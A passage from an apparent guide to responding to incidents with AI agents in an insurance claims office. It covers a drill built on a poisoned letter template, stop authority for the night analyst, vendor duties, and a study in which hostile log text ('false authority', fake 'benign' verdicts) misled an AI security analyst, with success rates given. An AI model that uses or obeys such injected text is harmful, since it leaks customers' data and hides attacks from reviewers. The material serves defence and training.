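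In this hour-long exercise, an outside company supplies the correspondence agent's letter templates. The agent sends about three letters a minute. An adversary has changed one template, adding a hidden instruction to include the full accident file. Only the facilitator knows this at the start.

| Minute | Event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is 02:10 on Saturday. Two letters to claimants contain other drivers' medical details. | Does the analyst hold all letters or investigate first? |
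| 10 | The duty manager doesn't answer the phone. | May the analyst act alone? |
| 20 | An engineer offers to restart the agent, which "usually fixes it". | What must somebody copy first? |
| 30 | It is 08:00. The model provider and the template company both say their systems worked normally. | Which of the office's own records could settle the matter? |
| 40 | Eleven letters have gone out. One recipient has posted a letter online. | Who tells the regulator, the customers and the press, and what do they say? |
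| 50 | The head of claims wants letters to resume by noon. | What evidence would be enough to restart? |

The facilitator should keep the clock running during arguments. If the analyst spends 15 minutes trying to reach the duty manager, 45 more letters go out. An observer writes down when the group made each decision, who made it and what information was missing. Each problem then gets an owner and a deadline.

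A tabletop exercise can't show whether the controls work. Everyone may agree to hold the letters without realising that the hold doesn't stop those already in the mail server's queue. A technical drill on the test copy would reveal that in minutes.

### Who may stop the system at night

The Coalition for Secure AI provides a sample responsibility matrix. In it, the AI engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander has the final say on doing so, the lawyers advise and the press office is informed. The press office prepares external statements, and the lawyers have the final say on them.

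The matrix is clear enough for office hours, but it has no column for the analyst on shift, who may be the only responder awake at 02:10. The claims office can solve this by giving the analyst written authority to hold letters or payments, hide a note or pause one agent. The analyst needs the commander's approval to stop the whole office, unless serious harm is continuing and nobody has answered within ten minutes. The lawyers can advise after the hold begins.

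Rough costs help managers accept this arrangement. Holding letters for an hour delays 180 of them and costs £180, assuming £1 per delay. If an attack is real and one letter in ten discloses private details, sending them causes 18 disclosures, which cost £9,000 at £500 each. Since £180 is 2% of £9,000, holding the letters is worthwhile if the analyst thinks the chance of a real attack is above 2%. Stopping the whole office delays about 830 runs and costs about £830, so the chance would have to exceed about 9%.

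Managers also have to promise not to punish analysts for reasonable false alarms, or analysts will hesitate regardless of the policy. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, recommends that executives lead preparation for AI incidents because a failure can stop the business. Brennen adds that every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before deployment, since finding the cause may take weeks. The plan should specify the night analyst's authority.

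Night cover is expensive because keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes four and a half people working 37.5 hours each, or five or six after allowing for holidays and sickness. An insurer with a small security team may have to use an outside SOC, and the contract must then give the SOC's analysts permission to use the stop controls.

### What analysts and engineers need to learn from each other

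Security analysts can investigate agent incidents without knowing how to train a model, but they need to know that one clean replay proves little, that an agent's explanation is weak evidence, and that a note can affect a run weeks after another agent wrote it. Teams can train them by giving them a trace and asking them to find the first hostile text.

AI engineers often respond to a fault by restarting an agent, changing its instructions and trying again. During an attack, this can destroy evidence. Engineers have to learn to copy the evidence first, record every change, and keep a chain of custody, which is a record of who handled each piece of evidence and when. Brennen lists nine topics that an AI incident policy should cover, including custody instructions, how to reproduce an incident, and when to watch suspicious activity instead of interrupting it. Watching may reveal more of an attack,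 but the claims office should never watch while real customers' files are being sent out.

Engineers and analysts can practise in the same drill. The engineer preserves a copy of a suspect agent, and the analyst tries to reconstruct the agent's last hour of activity from it. If the analyst gets stuck, the engineer learns which record was missing.

### Duties of the deployer, the model provider and the tool vendor

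The Coalition for Secure AI divides responsibility between providers and consumers of AI. It counts agent developers and companies that host the model's interface as providers. Providers are responsible for the model's basic robustness, its safety training and the servers that run it. Consumers control the prompts and content they give the model, filter its use in their application and detect incidents. A claims office also needs to distinguish the model provider from the tool and memory vendors.

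| Party | Between incidents | During an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the insurer) | Limits the agents' authority, tests the whole system and keeps its own records | Stops the harm, coordinates the investigation and tells customers and regulators |
| Model provider | Secures the model service and announces changes | Preserves logs and confirms the exact model version |
| Tool or memory vendor | Secures its product, explains the default settings and announces changes | Supplies records of calls and stored data, and disables a compromised component |

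A deployer that keeps no records of its own may be unable to find the cause of an incident, as an invented scenario from the AI Safety Institute illustrates. Hidden text in a report makes a planning agent ship goods in the middle of the night. The model's developer says the model is normal, and the agent's supplier says the agent received an unexpected command. Both statements may be true, but the user still doesn't know what to fix. The institute gives two similar scenarios, about a badly trained business assistant and a poisoned customer-service database. All three illustrate a plausible dispute but don't show how often it happens.

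The deployer may also be responsible by default. Under the UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting, as the institute describes it, an automated system's actions are attributed to the person using it unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A model law is not binding until a country adopts it, so the insurer's lawyers must check which law applies. The contract should at least require notice before model or tool changes, permission for attack tests, a contact who answers at night and participation in one exercise a year.

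### AI agents as SOC analysts

An AI agent can collect the trace, sign-in records and past alerts for a suspicious payment in seconds, so it could plausibly shorten triage. The best independent example of this benefit is an investigation in which METR's agents searched more transcripts than people could have read, but also made serious errors.

In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents that do security work. They conclude that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. They also point out that success on a task doesn't show whether an agent used the evidence faithfully or stayed within its permitted scope.

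An adversary writes part of the evidence that an AI analyst reads. An attacker chooses the web address in a request, the username in a failed sign-in and the wording of an email, all of which end up in logs. Pandey and Bhujang tested how this affects an AI analyst by asking GPT-4o-mini to label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Each task used 200 synthetic entries, including 120 attacks with hostile text added.

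The most effective text either falsely claimed to come from a security administrator who had approved the activity or imitated the end of the log and added a verdict of "benign". The table shows how often each kind succeeded without a defence and when the software marked log fields as untrusted and restricted the model's answers to fixed choices.

| Task | False authority, no defence | False authority, restricted answers | Fake verdict, no defence | Fake verdict, restricted answers |
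|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summarise | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable. The manipulated summaries usually left out the attack or softened it without calling the event benign, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. The defences also interacted unexpectedly. Marking the fields as untrusted cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labelling to 15%, but restricting the answers as well raised it to 33%. A team therefore has to test each combination of defences on each task.

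GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a current one may do much better. The logs were synthetic, and the attackers couldn't adapt to the model's answers. No test included the attacks without inserted text, which would have shown how often the model made mistakes by itself. However, text made to look like encoded data never misled the model, so it could evidently recognise the underlying attacks. The results are good evidence that hostile log text can mislead an AI analyst, but the percentages don't apply to other products.

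Staff are more tempted to trust an AI analyst as their workload grows. If a detector checks every run in the claims office, staff face about 200 alerts a day, most of them false. Cutting the time per alert from ten minutes to three would save over 23 hours a day. Letting the AI close alerts alone would save even more, but if hostile text fooled it a third of the time, the office would lose a third of the true alerts the detector found. Checking a random 10% of the closed alerts would catch only one in ten of those mistakes, though it would help measure how common they are.

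It is safer to let the AI gather records, group related alerts and raise an alert's priority, while a person closes any alert involving money or private data. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support a harmless verdict. A human analyst can then see when the only support is a sentence the attacker wrote. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI forensic tools can also become targets, and suggests running them in isolated environments. The inventory and the quarterly attack test should include the AI analyst, like any other agent.

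### Measures and how they can mislead

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the attack's first effect to the first useful alert | It leaves out attacks that nobody has found |
| Time to contain | From that alert to the last further effect | Staff may stop the clock when they press a control, while queued actions continue |
| Affected runs per incident | Runs that read or acted on the hostile text | Missing records of memory reads make the number smaller |
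| Share of attack paths tested | Known paths tested since the last relevant change | Unmapped paths don't count, and a harmless path counts as much as one that leads to payments |
| Share of derived state recovered | False notes, approvals and other results that staff corrected, out of all those the attack produced | Deleting the whole memory removes every false note |
| False alerts per analyst | False alerts handled in one shift | It falls if the detector becomes less sensitive or an AI analyst wrongly closes alerts |
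| Attack surface minutes | How long a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it | The answer depends on when the clock starts |

Better detection can make the average time to detect look worse. If the office has found three attacks, after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, its average is 20 minutes. If a new detector then finds an attack that has been running for four days, the average rises to about 24 hours. The office should report the longest-running attack separately and use attack tests to estimate how many attacks it misses.

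Teams should report the share of derived state recovered together with the amount of true information lost, because otherwise a full rollback can score as well as selective repair. The recovered share is more reliable in a test, where staff can read every note the agents saved, than in a real incident, where nobody can be sure how many items are false.

Help Net Security explains that attack surface minutes adapt "dwell time", the time an intruder remains undetected, to measure exposure. The metric is meant to show when a team needs continuous monitoring or automatic containment. The earlier figure of 40 minutes for the storm letter counts from when the false note entered memory. Counting from the letter's arrival 11 weeks earlier gives about 111,000 minutes. If the office had launched 150 days before the attack, with the document retriever already able to write shared notes, the weakness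 had been open for 216,000 minutes. The last figure fits the definition best, because the retriever's permission was the weakness. A manager who sees only the 40 minutes might pay for faster analysts and leave the permission in place.

Real incidents will probably be too few to show a trend. If there are only two in a quarter, one unanswered phone call can double the average time to contain. The weekly trials of the stop controls add 13 timings each quarter. The office should report these separately because staff know the trials are coming.
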